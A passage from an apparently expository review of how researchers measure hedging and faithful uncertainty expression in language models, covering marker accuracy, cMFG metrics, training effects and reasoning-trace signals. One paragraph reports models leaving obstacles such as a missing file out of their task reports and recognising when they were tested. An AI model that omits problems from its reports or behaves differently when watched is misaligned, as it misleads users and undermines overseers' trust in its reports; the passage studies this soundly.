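Such mistakes can make hedges look much better at predicting wrong answers than they are. "I'm not sure which team you're referring to" expresses uncertainty but contains no answer. If all 247 replies had stayed in the data as hedged wrong answers, the share of wrong answers with a hedge would have doubled to about 49%. The AUROC would have risen from 0.57 to about 0.69, entirely because of replies that made no claim.

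Sadi and colleagues recommend comparing the labels with the categories in the rubric before any analysis. Here, counting the labels in each category would have revealed the problem. The published numbers imply that, before the audit, the only factual replies recorded as abstentions were four in which the model had returned no text. The study had removed key details from half its questions, so the lack of any written abstentions should have looked suspicious.

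The questions need checking too. Fourteen of the 142 began with something like "Which of the following", but the prompt left out the options. The models answered the clear versions of these 14 wrongly 91.8% of the time. Without them, the error rates were 34.1% for clear questions and 48.8% for underspecified ones, so the main comparison still holds. But in a study with fewer questions, a few unanswerable ones could easily change whether hedging appears to track errors.

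The raters scored each response for both correctness and hedging, so their judgment of one could have influenced the other. Sadi and colleagues had planned to ask each question repeatedly to see how consistent the answers were, but did not, so their results can't show whether a model that didn't hedge was uncertain.

### The accuracy of individual phrases

A yes-or-no code treats "I'm fairly certain" and "I'm only guessing" as the same thing. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, calculated a separate accuracy for each phrase. They call such phrases epistemic markers, and define the "marker confidence" of marker W, for model M on dataset D, as the share of answers containing W that are right:

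Conf(W, D, M) = (1 / |Q_W|) × Σ correct(q)

Q_W is the set of questions in D that the model answered using W, and |Q_W| is the number of those questions. The sum runs over every question q in Q_W, and correct(q) is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If a model writes "fairly certain" in 200 answers and 170 are right, the marker confidence of "fairly certain" is 0.85.

This method doesn't depend on what people usually mean by a phrase. If a model consistently used "doubtful" for its best answers, the measure would still work. The method also doesn't require deciding how much confidence a plain statement expresses, because answers without a marker form a group with its own accuracy.

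Liu and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Qwen2.5) on seven datasets covering general knowledge, mathematics, medicine and law. They prompted each model to include one marker in its answer, so the hedges were requested, and spontaneous ones may behave differently. On the training questions from one dataset, the researchers calculated the share of answers with each marker that were correct. They used that share as the confidence for test answers with the same marker, either in that dataset or in another. For comparison, they also asked the models for a confidence score from 0 to 100.

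| Source of the confidence value | Average ECE | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Marker accuracy from the same dataset | 0.08 | 0.05 to 0.11 |
| Marker accuracy from another dataset | 0.18 | 0.10 to 0.25 |
| Number stated by the model | 0.17 | 0.08 to 0.24 |

Within one dataset, markers were better calibrated than stated numbers for every model except GPT-4o. But when the values came from another dataset, markers were less well calibrated than the numbers for every model except Llama.

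The low ECE within a dataset doesn't mean the markers help identify wrong answers, because markers that all had the same accuracy would also get a low ECE. The markers in this study may have been close to that case, since their accuracies within a dataset had a standard deviation of only about a fifth of their mean. None of the study's seven metrics is an AUROC, so the results don't show how well the markers separated right answers from wrong ones.

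A marker's accuracy tended to be lower on datasets with harder questions. The average correlation between a marker's accuracy and the model's overall accuracy on a dataset was 0.76. If "fairly certain" had an accuracy of 0.85 on trivia and 0.60 on law, anyone who applied the trivia value to law would overestimate its accuracy by 0.25. If every other marker's accuracy fell by the same amount, the ranking of the markers would stay the same, and so would the AUROC within each subject.

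The second failure is more serious because the ranking of markers changed between datasets. The rank correlation between the same markers in different datasets averaged 0.21, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The largest Qwen model had the highest value, 0.37. A phrase that appeared with a model's most accurate answers in one subject could therefore appear with some of its least accurate answers in another.

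Part of this disorder is noise. Liu and colleagues included markers that occurred as few as ten times in a dataset, and they estimated that an accuracy based on ten answers is uncertain by about 23 percentage points. The uncertainty falls to about 10 points with 50 answers and 5 with 200. But the average rank correlation was still only 0.21 when they required at least 100 occurrences, so small samples probably don't explain all of the disorder.

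They also count it as a failure that only 4 of the 49 combinations of model and dataset had a marker with an accuracy below 10%. This is poor evidence, because a model that always gives its best answer should almost never have such a marker. On a yes-or-no question, a model that assigns its answer a 10% chance of being right should give the other answer, and even a blind guess among five options is right 20% of the time.

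Marker accuracies varied less across datasets for models with higher overall accuracy, with a correlation of −0.88 across only seven models. Newer models might therefore use markers more consistently, although Liu and Cohan's similar method for predicting GPT-5's own confidence also transferred poorly to other datasets.

Even one dataset can be too varied. The average ECE within a dataset was 0.16 for MMLU, which mixes many subjects, and between 0.06 and 0.10 for the mathematics, medicine and law datasets. Anyone using marker accuracy should therefore calculate it on questions of the same kind and difficulty as those the model will face. A sensible minimum would be about 200 uses of each phrase, which rules out most of the rarer phrases.

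### Assumptions and omissions

A hedge count only captures doubts that the model puts into words. If a user asks "Of which tribe was this chief?" and the model replies "Apache", the count is zero and the answer matches the answer key, although the model has guessed which chief the user meant. "Assuming you mean Geronimo, Apache" would let the user check that guess, but most lists of hedge words would give it the same score as "Apache" alone.

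In *Wrong with Confidence*, only 27 of the 471 attempted answers to underspecified questions (5.7%) named an assumption or mentioned the missing context. The researchers searched for set phrases, so they probably missed some disclosures that were worded differently. They recommend coding whether an answer discloses its assumed interpretation, separately from whether it is right.

Omissions are a larger problem when a model carries out a task and then reports on its own work. In two tests described in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) lists highlights from the system card, including that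 the two models otherwise had similar results to their predecessor on most alignment tests. It also lists more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised when it was being tested, so its reports in ordinary use could differ from those in the tests.

Counting hedges doesn't help, as an invented example shows. A user asks an agent to analyse twelve monthly sales files, but the March file is missing.

| Final report | Hedges | Mentions the missing file |
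|---|---|---|
| "Sales rose by 4% over the year." | 0 | No |
| "Sales probably rose by 4% over the year." | 1 | No |
| "Sales rose by 4% over eleven months. The March file was missing." | 0 | Yes |

The first and third reports have the same score, though only the third tells the user what went wrong. The second seems the most cautious, but "probably" gives the user no reason to look for a missing file. A better detector would produce the same scores, because all three counts are already correct.

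Finding omissions requires a record of what the model encountered. A researcher can remove a file from each of 100 tasks, use the logs to find the tasks in which the model tried to open it, and check whether the final reports for those tasks mention the missing file. If the model tried to open the file in 80 tasks and 24 of those reports don't mention that it was missing, the omission rate is 30%. The other 20 tasks are excluded because the model never discovered that the file was missing.

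## Testing hedges against the model's own confidence

An answer key can show that a model stated a false claim too firmly, but not whether the wording misreported the model's own confidence. Suppose a bridge opened in 1932, but a model learned the wrong date in training and answers 1931 every time. "It opened in 1931" is wrong but faithful to the model's confidence, because its answers show no sign of doubt. "It may have opened in 1931" would serve readers better but would misreport that confidence. If a model instead answers 1932 in eight of 20 attempts and gives various other years in the rest, "It opened in 1932" is true but unfaithful.

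In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) turned this idea into a score. Later researchers have kept its basic design but changed the details.

### Scoring one answer

The procedure has five steps.

1. **Split the answer into claims.** An AI judge usually does this.
2. **Sample more answers.** Ask the model the same question again, typically 20 times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ.
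3. **Count contradictions.** A judge compares each claim with each new answer. The model's confidence in claim A is conf(A) = 1 − (contradicting answers / all new answers).
4. **Score decisiveness.** A judge rates how likely the claim sounds, from 0 to 1, using only the wording of the original answer.
5. **Take the gap.** Subtract the average absolute gap between decisiveness and confidence from 1:

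faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) × Σ |dec(A) − conf(A)|

Here n is the number of claims, and the sum is over all claims. Suppose a model writes "Canberra is the capital of Australia. I think its founding was in 1913, but I'm not sure." The judge scores the first claim 1.0 for decisiveness and the second 0.5. None of the 20 new answers contradicts the first claim and two contradict the second, so the model's confidence is 1.0 in the first and 0.9 in the second. The gaps between decisiveness and confidence are 0 and 0.4, which average 0.2, so the answer scores 0.8. Here the second claim lowers the score because it is hedged too much, but a claim that sounded 0.4 too sure would lower it by the same amount.

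Counting contradictions works better than requiring the answers to match. "Honolulu" and "Hawaii" are different answers to the question of where Barack Obama was born, but they don't contradict each other, so neither reduces confidence in the other. Refusals are harder to handle. Yona and colleagues instructed their judge to treat a refusal as contradicting nothing, so a model that refuses 15 times and gives the same answer five times would have a confidence of 1.0. Later studies count a comparison as half a contradiction if the judge finds it unclear. If the judge found comparisons with refusals unclear, the same model's confidence would be 0.625.

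Twenty samples give only a rough estimate of a model's confidence in any one claim. If the model's true rate of agreement is 0.7, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.10. Even if the model's wording matched its true confidence exactly, the average gap between the wording and the estimate would be about 0.08, so its measured faithfulness would be about 0.92.

The confidence estimate also depends on how the researcher samples answers. Suppose a model gives one single-token answer with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3. Lowering the temperature, the usual setting for randomness, from 1 to 0.5 would raise the first answer's share to about 0.84. At a temperature of zero, every sample would normally be the same and confidence would be 1.0. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) used beam search instead of random sampling. Beam search looks for the most probable wordings,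 so the share of its outputs that agree does not estimate how often the model would give that answer. Confidence scores from studies that use different methods may therefore not be comparable.

The decisiveness score may be the weaker half of the measurement. Liu, Yona and colleagues added hedges from the 2019 web survey of probability words to 300 answers, then compared the judge's scores with the survey's human ratings. The original scoring method from Yona and colleagues correlated at only 0.21 with the human ratings, while a new prompt and judge reached 0.67. The new prompt included scored examples of four phrases from the survey, such as "probably" and "about even", so this partly tested whether the judge followed its examples. On a harder test, using longer texts that humans had rated for assertiveness, the new method's correlation was 0.68.

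### Averaging over many answers

The simplest summary of a model is its average score over all its answers, which Yona and colleagues call mean faithful generation (MFG). It can make a model that never hedges look excellent. Suppose a model makes 100 one-claim answers, all with a decisiveness of 1.0. Its intrinsic confidence is 1.0 for 90 of them and 0.2 for the other ten. The first group scores 1.0 for faithfulness and the second 0.2, so the mean is

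(90 × 1.0 + 10 × 0.2) / 100 = 0.92

The model did not hedge any of the ten answers that it would usually contradict. If a model always sounds certain, its MFG equals its average confidence, so easier questions raise the score without any change in how the model writes.

Conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG) is meant to prevent this. The researcher sorts answers into ten equal bands of intrinsic confidence, averages the faithfulness scores within each band, and averages the bands with equal weight. In the example, the ten doubtful answers count as much as the 90 confident ones, and the score falls to 0.60. If the model had answers in every band, it would score about 0.5, the baseline Yona and colleagues use.

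The paper also gives 0.5 as the baseline cMFG for a random level of decisiveness, but this holds only if the wording is always either fully certain or fully doubtful. If decisiveness were spread evenly between 0 and 1, cMFG would be about 0.67, and a stock hedge with a constant decisiveness of 0.5 would get 0.75. A cMFG above 0.5 therefore doesn't show that a model's wording follows its confidence. Researchers should also report the correlation between decisiveness and confidence.

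Another problem is that the example has answers in only two of the ten bands, so the result depends on how the eight empty bands are treated. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* that cMFG can penalise a model just for having a narrow range of confidence. Their alternative, cMFG*, sorts the answers by confidence and divides them into groups of equal size. It then weights each group by how much of the confidence scale it covers, ignoring parts of the scale outside the model's range. The table applies each summary to the 100 answers and to those of a second model with the same confidence but perfectly faithful wording.

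| Summary | Never hedges | Perfectly faithful |
|---|---|---|
| MFG | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| cMFG, leaving out empty bands | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| cMFG, counting empty bands as zero | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| cMFG* | 0.60 | 1.00 |

All four summaries usually leave out questions the model declined to answer. Yona and colleagues found that models declined about 1% of the time with a standard prompt and 10% when told to hedge if uncertain. Scores from two prompts can therefore cover somewhat different questions.

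### Asking models to hedge

Yona and colleagues tested three Gemini models and two GPT models on two sets of factual questions. With a standard prompt, none of the models hedged at all, and cMFG was between 0.52 and 0.57. The researchers also tried telling the models to hedge when uncertain, showing them examples, and asking for less specific answers when the models weren't sure of the details. Only two of the 40 combinations of model, prompt and dataset scored above 0.60. Gemini Ultra had the highest score, 0.70, but even then its decisiveness was only weakly linked to its confidence.

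Asking a model to hedge can change its answer as well as its wording. One model's first answer to who wrote the screenplay of *The Dress* was Harold Pinter, with no hedge. When it was prompted to express uncertainty, its answer was "probably Alex van Warmerdam". The two scores for that question therefore concern different claims.

*MetaFaith* tested 16 models on ten datasets, including mathematics and science questions. Without instructions to hedge, average cMFG ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 across models. Choosing the best of five prompts for each dataset raised the range to between 0.50 and 0.62. Across datasets and prompts, average decisiveness and confidence were correlated to a statistically significant degree for only two of the 16 models.

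Liu, Yona and colleagues interpret scores below 0.5 as worse than random wording, but the scores may be this low because the calculation counted empty bands as zero. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.26 on SciQ, a set of school science questions. A model that nearly always sounds certain could hardly score so low on easy questions otherwise. The same explanation would fit a side experiment in which the researchers used the average of the model's stated confidence instead of sampling and got scores between 0.02 and 0.10. If a model always stated about 90% confidence, nine of the ten bands would be empty.

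MetaFaith also introduces a method of the same name for improving the scores. The researchers ask GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. These prompts describe the model as having high "metacognitive sensitivity", or good awareness of its own certainty, and the most effective kind also gives examples of hedges. The researchers used 20 versions of each kind to check that the results didn't depend on exact wording.

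| Average cMFG on PopQA, a set of factual questions | Simple request to hedge | Hedge examples only | Metacognitive description only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

Either part alone produced at least half of the gain. Accuracy stayed about the same, and human judges preferred the new answers to those from the simple request 83% of the time. But a stock hedge could score at least as high as the best average, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from putting hedges in the right places. The hedge examples may also help models match the judge's scale. In the version Gani and colleagues used, the prompt gives a number for each of 17 phrases, such as 0.92 for "almost certain".

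Methods that improve calibration against the truth did not reliably improve faithfulness. Liu, Yona and colleagues tested three of them on four models and four datasets. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's confidence values with a single number, raised cMFG in eight of 16 cases. Fact-and-Reflection, which has the model state facts and reflect on them before answering, lowered it from 0.51–0.62 to 0.17–0.29. The third method, SAR, lowered it to 0.17 or less. SAR estimates uncertainty and does not reword answers, so its low scores may come from a change in the confidence values. Empty bands could account for part of both drops.

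### Giving each phrase the model's own meaning

All these tests assume that a phrase means what people usually take it to mean. In their study of 13 models and 11 datasets, described earlier, Liu and Cohan instead assigned each phrase a value based on the model's own confidence when using it.

They define the marker internal confidence of a phrase as the model's average intrinsic confidence in the sentences where it uses that phrase:

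MIC(E, M, D) = (1 / S) × Σ conf(s)

E is the phrase, M the model and D the dataset. S is the number of sentences that contain the phrase, and the sum runs over those sentences. The measure resembles marker accuracy, but it uses agreement between samples instead of an answer key. If a model writes "likely" in three sentences with intrinsic confidence of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the value for "likely" is their average, 0.8. The analysis groups sentences without a hedge together and treats that group as another marker.

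Seven metrics describe how stable and how distinct these values are.

| Metric | What it measures | Range across the 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| In-domain error | How far a phrase's value is from the confidence behind its uses on new questions from the same dataset | 0.08 to 0.16 |
| Cross-domain error | The same, with the value taken from another dataset | 0.12 to 0.29 |
| Variation across datasets | How much one phrase's value changes from dataset to dataset (standard deviation divided by mean) | 0.11 to 0.40 |
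| Variation within a dataset | How much the values of different phrases differ from each other (same formula) | 0.08 to 0.29 |
| Rank correlation | Whether phrases keep the same order from dataset to dataset | 0.32 to 0.90 |
| Correlation with accuracy | Whether a phrase's value rises on datasets where the model is more accurate | 0.07 to 0.70 |
| Correlation with cMFG | Whether a phrase's value rises on datasets where the model is more faithful by human readings | −0.66 to 0.68 |

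For Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, the average confidence behind a hedge depended on the dataset, so values from one dataset can fail on another. On PopQA, the average was 0.63 for "likely" and 0.50 for "possibly". On SciQ, the averages were 0.96 and 0.86. The model was surer, on average, when it wrote "possibly" about school science than when it wrote "likely" about the people and works in PopQA. Within PopQA, the averages for six common hedges were all between 0.50 and 0.66, while the confidence behind each one had a standard deviation of 0.13 to 0.18. A reader who knew which of the six the model had used could infer little about its confidence in a particular sentence.

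As with marker accuracy, a model can have low errors because its phrases vary little in value. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest errors, at 0.08 within a dataset and 0.12 across datasets, but its phrases also had almost the same value, with a variation of only 0.08. It would be useful to compare these errors with the error from ignoring the phrase and predicting the dataset's average confidence every time.

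The rank correlations look more encouraging, at 0.68 or higher for most models, but much of that correlation came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan excluded the unhedged sentences, the correlation fell for 11 of the 13 models.

| Model | With unhedged sentences | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.76 | 0.03 |
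| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.68 | 0.80 |

For most of the models, whether they hedged was more consistently informative than which hedge they used. Coding hedges only as present or absent may therefore lose less information than it seems to when measuring intrinsic confidence.

The prompt probably contributed to these results. It told models to hedge precisely and asked for "only your hedged answer", so even a model that was certain had a reason to hedge. Qwen3-32B wrote that it was "uncertain" that the handball player Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, although none of its samples disagreed. The phrases that models used with high confidence also had the largest gaps between that confidence and the confidence people would infer from them, which is what unnecessary hedging would produce.

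On the four models that Liu and Cohan tested, a metacognitive prompt reduced the variation between phrases, for example from 0.29 to 0.13 for Llama 3.1 8B. Prompts that raise cMFG can therefore bring wording closer to human readings on average without making individual phrases more informative.

### Other ways to estimate confidence

Sampling is one way to estimate intrinsic confidence, and another method can give a different result for the same text. Gani and colleagues compared three methods on reasoning models, which write a long trace before they answer. Ordinary sampling works poorly on these traces because two traces can reach the same conclusion in different ways. The researchers therefore keep the trace up to a given step, generate ten continuations from that point, and count how many are consistent with the original step. They do this for up to 20 steps per trace.

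Their other two methods need access to the model's internal values. DeepConf measures how strongly the model favours its leading candidates for the next token. RCC combines token probabilities with links between the model's internal representations of successive steps, and it carries some confidence forward from earlier steps. The table gives average cMFG* across five datasets, using prompts with no special instructions about hedging.

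| Confidence estimate | DeepSeek-R1-8B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| RCC | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| DeepConf | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Sampling | 0.66 | 0.67 |

DeepSeek-R1-8B is more faithful than QwQ-32B by two of the methods and slightly less faithful by the third. A researcher who used only one method could report either model as the more faithful one, depending on the method.

The disagreement also appears in single traces. In one legal example, QwQ-32B reached the right answer in cautious language, with an average decisiveness of 0.565. DeepConf gave an average confidence of 0.676 and a faithfulness of 0.870, RCC gave 0.726 and 0.747, and sampling gave 0.880 and 0.615. The faithfulness scores average the gap at each step, so they can't be calculated from the overall averages. The reasoning was stable under resampling, although its wording expressed doubt.

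Some of the differences come from scaling. DeepConf has no natural upper limit, so Gani and colleagues divide its score by 8 and cap the result at 1. A raw score of 6 becomes a confidence of 0.75. Dividing by 10 would have made it 0.60 and changed every measured gap. Rank correlations don't depend on the divisor, except through the cap, but they also varied widely. Across whole traces, the correlation between decisiveness and confidence was 0.63 with DeepConf and 0.10 with sampling. It is therefore safer to treat a claim about faithfulness as a claim about how wording relates to one particular estimate of confidence.

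Telling reasoning models to express their own sense of certainty, with or without a metacognitive system prompt, changed average cMFG* by approximately zero under all three methods, although accuracy improved. The same prompts had helped ordinary models.

### Training for faithful expression

A model can be trained to match its hedges to its own confidence without an answer key, because the training labels come from its sampled answers. Bryan Eikema and colleagues did this in 2025 with a method called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. They sample answers from a model, add hedges that match how well the samples agree, and fine-tune the model on the result. For instance, an answer that most of the samples support might get "probably", and one that few support might get "possibly". They report that the method substantially reduced the gap between wording and confidence on factual questions while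 preserving accuracy. Because the method is meant to leave the model's answers unchanged, a model that consistently gives the same wrong answer should still state it firmly after training.

Other kinds of training change faithfulness as a side effect. Liu, Yona and colleagues tested Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, after each of three stages of training. When they asked it to hedge, using the best prompt for each dataset, its average cMFG was 0.52 after the first stage, 0.53 after the second and 0.55 after the third. Without that request, the scores were 0.40, 0.40 and 0.38. The later stages may have made the model slightly better at following the request, but they did not make it more faithful by default.

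Training on reasoning traces had a much larger effect. Gani and colleagues compared two ordinary models with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned on traces written by DeepSeek-R1. These are the results on graduate-level questions, with RCC as the estimate of confidence:

| Model | Decisiveness | Confidence | cMFG* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on traces | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
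| Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained on traces | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.64 |

After training, the models questioned and corrected themselves far more, but their confidence did not fall. They seem to have learned hesitant wording as part of the style of a reasoning trace. Someone who counted their hedges would wrongly conclude that training had made them less confident.

Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's output, can have the opposite effect. DeepSeek-R1-8B and Qwen3-8B share a base model, but DeepSeek-R1-8B was trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. On a set of very hard expert questions, with confidence estimated by DeepConf, DeepSeek-R1-8B had a cMFG* score of 0.785 and Qwen3-8B had 0.546. Qwen3-8B had very high confidence but sounded much less decisive. Both results involve training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so the effect evidently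 depends on the model and the details of the training as well as the source of the traces.

### When the samples agree on an error

The main objection to testing hedges this way is that all 20 samples can contain the same mistake. In a test story used by Gani and colleagues, someone moves a logbook from the passenger cabin to the cockpit dashboard, and the model is asked where another character, Charles, would look for it. The correct answer is the cabin. QwQ-32B chose the dashboard after three steps of reasoning, with a sampling confidence of 1.000. DeepSeek-R1-8B chose the cabin after 147 steps, with a sampling confidence of 0.535.

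QwQ-32B's decisiveness was 0.667, so its faithfulness was also 0.667. To get a perfect faithfulness score, it would have had to sound more certain of its wrong answer, which would have given less warning to readers who rely on hedges to spot errors.

Yona and colleagues reply that faithfulness and accuracy are separate targets. They argue that if a model can't tell its true claims from its false ones, calibrating it against the truth would make it hedge every claim equally, and readers wouldn't know which to doubt. They say that a model's intrinsic confidence, by contrast, is in principle always available to it. They also describe a model trained on conspiracy theories that is very confident of a falsehood. If it wrote "I think so, but I'm really not sure", the hedge would misrepresent its confidence.

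This is a good defence of faithfulness as a measure of honest expression, but it doesn't make a faithful model safe to rely on. It is also unclear how far intrinsic confidence is available to the model. The probabilities exist, but a model writing one answer has no access to the other 19 it might have written. The weak correlations between wording and confidence suggest that most models make little use of whatever information they have.

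If the decisiveness of every claim equals the model's intrinsic confidence, the wording has the same ECE as that confidence. A researcher can therefore check separately whether the wording matches the agreement between samples and whether that agreement predicts the truth. Suppose a model firmly states 100 false claims, and its samples disagree on 70 of them. More faithful wording could warn readers about those 70. The samples all agree on the other 30, so faithful wording would still be firm, and only better knowledge or an outside check could help.

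## Using doubt in written reasoning to predict errors

Hedges in final answers are a weak sign of error, with an AUROC of about 0.57 in the five-model test described earlier. Many models also write a reasoning trace before they answer, which can give researchers thousands more words to search, including guesses that the model later dropped. For example, a trace might contain "Maybe it opened in 1931. Wait, the ceremony was in 1932" when the final answer is just "1932".

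A hedge in a reasoning trace is hard to interpret because it may concern a step that the model went on to settle, or it may be a habit from training. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of OLMo-3-7B that share a base model. Their AI judge found expressions of doubt in 33.1% of responses from the version fine-tuned to reason at length and in 1.0% of those from the ordinary version.

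Harder questions also bring more hedging. In *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*, Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025) studied traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models got about 70% of the mathematics problems in Omni-MATH right, and a typical trace had a hedge in 10% of its sentences. On Humanity's Last Exam, they got about 9% right, and a typical trace had a hedge in 20% of its sentences. Heavy hedging in a trace may therefore show that the question is hard without showing that the answer is wrong.

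Doubtful wording is somewhat related to a model's token probabilities. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Aha Moments* that sentences such as "Is that possible?" generally had lower probabilities than sentences that restated the puzzle. But averages over whole traces were misleading. As puzzles got harder, the average fell for number puzzles and rose for logic puzzles, perhaps because the models kept restating the clues.

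### Counting hedges against checks

Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, assume that doubt matters less if the model then checks its work. They therefore count phrases that express doubt and phrases that signal checking, using separate lists for each model because the wording of doubt varies between models. The procedure has four steps.

1. **Choose seed words.** Ask four language models, five times each, for words that people use when they are unsure and words that they use when testing an answer. Keep the words that come up in most runs and for most models, then pick the ten most typical of each kind. The hedges include "maybe" and "probably", and the checks include "recheck" and "verifying".
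2. **Collect phrases.** Take 90 traces from the model under study and list every phrase of one to three words that occurs in at least nine of them. Nobody needs to know which answers were right.
3. **Sort the phrases.** Use an embedding model, which represents meaning as a list of numbers, to compare each phrase with the two groups of seed words. Add it to the hedge list or the check list if it is clearly closer to one group, and otherwise discard it.
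4. **Calculate the ratio.** Count the hedges (h) and checks (v) in a new trace:

hedge-to-verify ratio = h / (v + 1)

Adding 1 avoids division by zero when a trace contains no checks. Pandey and colleagues set the cut-offs in the third step by inspecting each model's phrases, so the procedure isn't fully automatic.

Here are two invented traces for a question about how many tiles, each covering half a square metre, would cover a floor of 4 by 3 metres:

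> **Trace A.** The floor is 12 square metres, so maybe 24 tiles. Let me check: 24 × 0.5 = 12. Recheck the floor: 4 × 3 = 12. The answer is 24.
>
> **Trace B.** The floor is perhaps 12 square metres. Each tile is probably half a metre wide, so maybe 48 tiles. The answer is 48.

Trace A has one hedge and two checks, so its ratio is 1 / 3, or 0.33. Trace B has three hedges and no checks, so its ratio is 3. Trace B has the higher ratio and the wrong answer, as predicted. However, the ratio counts checking words without measuring whether the checks are correct, so trace A would get the same score if its arithmetic were wrong.

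The ratio also doesn't show whether the doubt comes before or after the checks. The order may matter, since *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) reports that the pattern of uncertainty over a trace, such as a rise or fall, predicted correct answers with an AUROC of up to 0.807.

The full SELFDOUBT score adds verbalized confidence. Each part is expressed in standard deviations from its average, so that neither dominates because of its scale:

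score = (average ratio − ratio) / SD of ratios + (confidence − average confidence) / SD of confidence

Suppose a model's ratios average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.8, and its stated confidence averages 90% with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the model states 95% confidence after trace A, the score is 0.83 + 0.5 = 1.33. If it states 90% after trace B, the score is −2.5 + 0 = −2.5. A higher score means the answer is more likely to be right.

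### Results on seven models

Pandey and colleagues tested seven models on three mostly multiple-choice benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), BBH (varied reasoning tasks) and MMLU-Pro (exam questions). They had full reasoning traces for four models and only the provider's summaries for the other three. One comparison method was semantic entropy, which samples several answers (ten in this study), groups those that mean the same thing and measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups.

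| Average AUROC | All models | Full traces | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELFDOUBT (ratio and stated confidence) | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trace length and stated confidence | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Hedge-to-verify ratio alone | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Stated confidence alone | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Trace length alone | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

SELFDOUBT's combined score beat semantic entropy (p = 0.001) with about a tenth of the compute. It beat trace length plus stated confidence by only 0.014, which could be chance (p = 0.15), and was slightly behind on summaries. Someone who already asks for a confidence number might do nearly as well by adding trace length, which requires no word lists.

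Traces with no hedges made up 25.4% of the 5,455 cases, and 96.1% of their answers were right. Overall accuracy was about 80.5%, which implies that traces with at least one hedge were right about 75% of the time. A lack of hedges was therefore good evidence that an answer was right, but hedging was a poor way to identify wrong answers.

One annotator reviewed the 54 hedge-free answers marked wrong and attributed 30 to faulty answer keys or grading and 16 to ambiguous questions, leaving eight clear errors. Counting only those eight as errors would raise the accuracy of hedge-free traces to 99.4%. But the review did not cover hedged traces, which presumably had some faulty grades too, so the fair comparison is still between the original accuracies, 96% for hedge-free traces and 75% for hedged ones.

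Pandey and colleagues also turned the method into a filter. It accepts answers whose traces contain no hedges, and any others with a combined score of at least zero. The filter kept 71% of the answers, and 89.7% of those were right. The published figures imply that about 58% of the rejected answers were also right, so the filter is better for deciding which answers to check than which to discard.

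### Telltale words and long traces

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues measured the share of sentences in each reasoning trace that contained a hedge. On Omni-MATH, the correlation between this share and correctness was −0.24 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.14 for Claude. On Humanity's Last Exam, the correlations were only −0.10 and −0.04. Individual words predicted errors better. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on Omni-MATH was about 30% when its trace contained the word "guess", compared with 72.5% overall.

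The researchers then tried a simple rule that marks an answer wrong if its reasoning trace contains any of the five words most strongly linked to errors. The rule's predictions had a correlation with correctness of 0.305 on Omni-MATH and 0.215 on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 0.065 and 0.085 for the models' stated confidence. These results probably overstate how well the words predict errors, because the researchers chose them using results from both benchmarks.

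Some of the 25 words most consistently linked to errors may also indicate the topic rather than doubt. The list includes "guess", "stuck" and "probably", but also "positions", "combination" and "four", which are common in counting problems. DeepSeek-R1 got 58% of discrete mathematics problems right, compared with 78% in algebra.

The length of a reasoning trace is an even simpler signal. In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) tested four 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on ten datasets. Longer traces were more often wrong, and length alone predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.69 to 0.74, compared with 0.60 for the ordinary model from the same family.

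Devic and colleagues also counted six words: "maybe", "perhaps", "possibly", "considering", "however" and "or". The average AUROC was between 0.68 and 0.73, almost the same as for trace length. A raw count of hedges in a trace may therefore mostly measure its length, and anyone who reports such a count should also report the AUROC of length.

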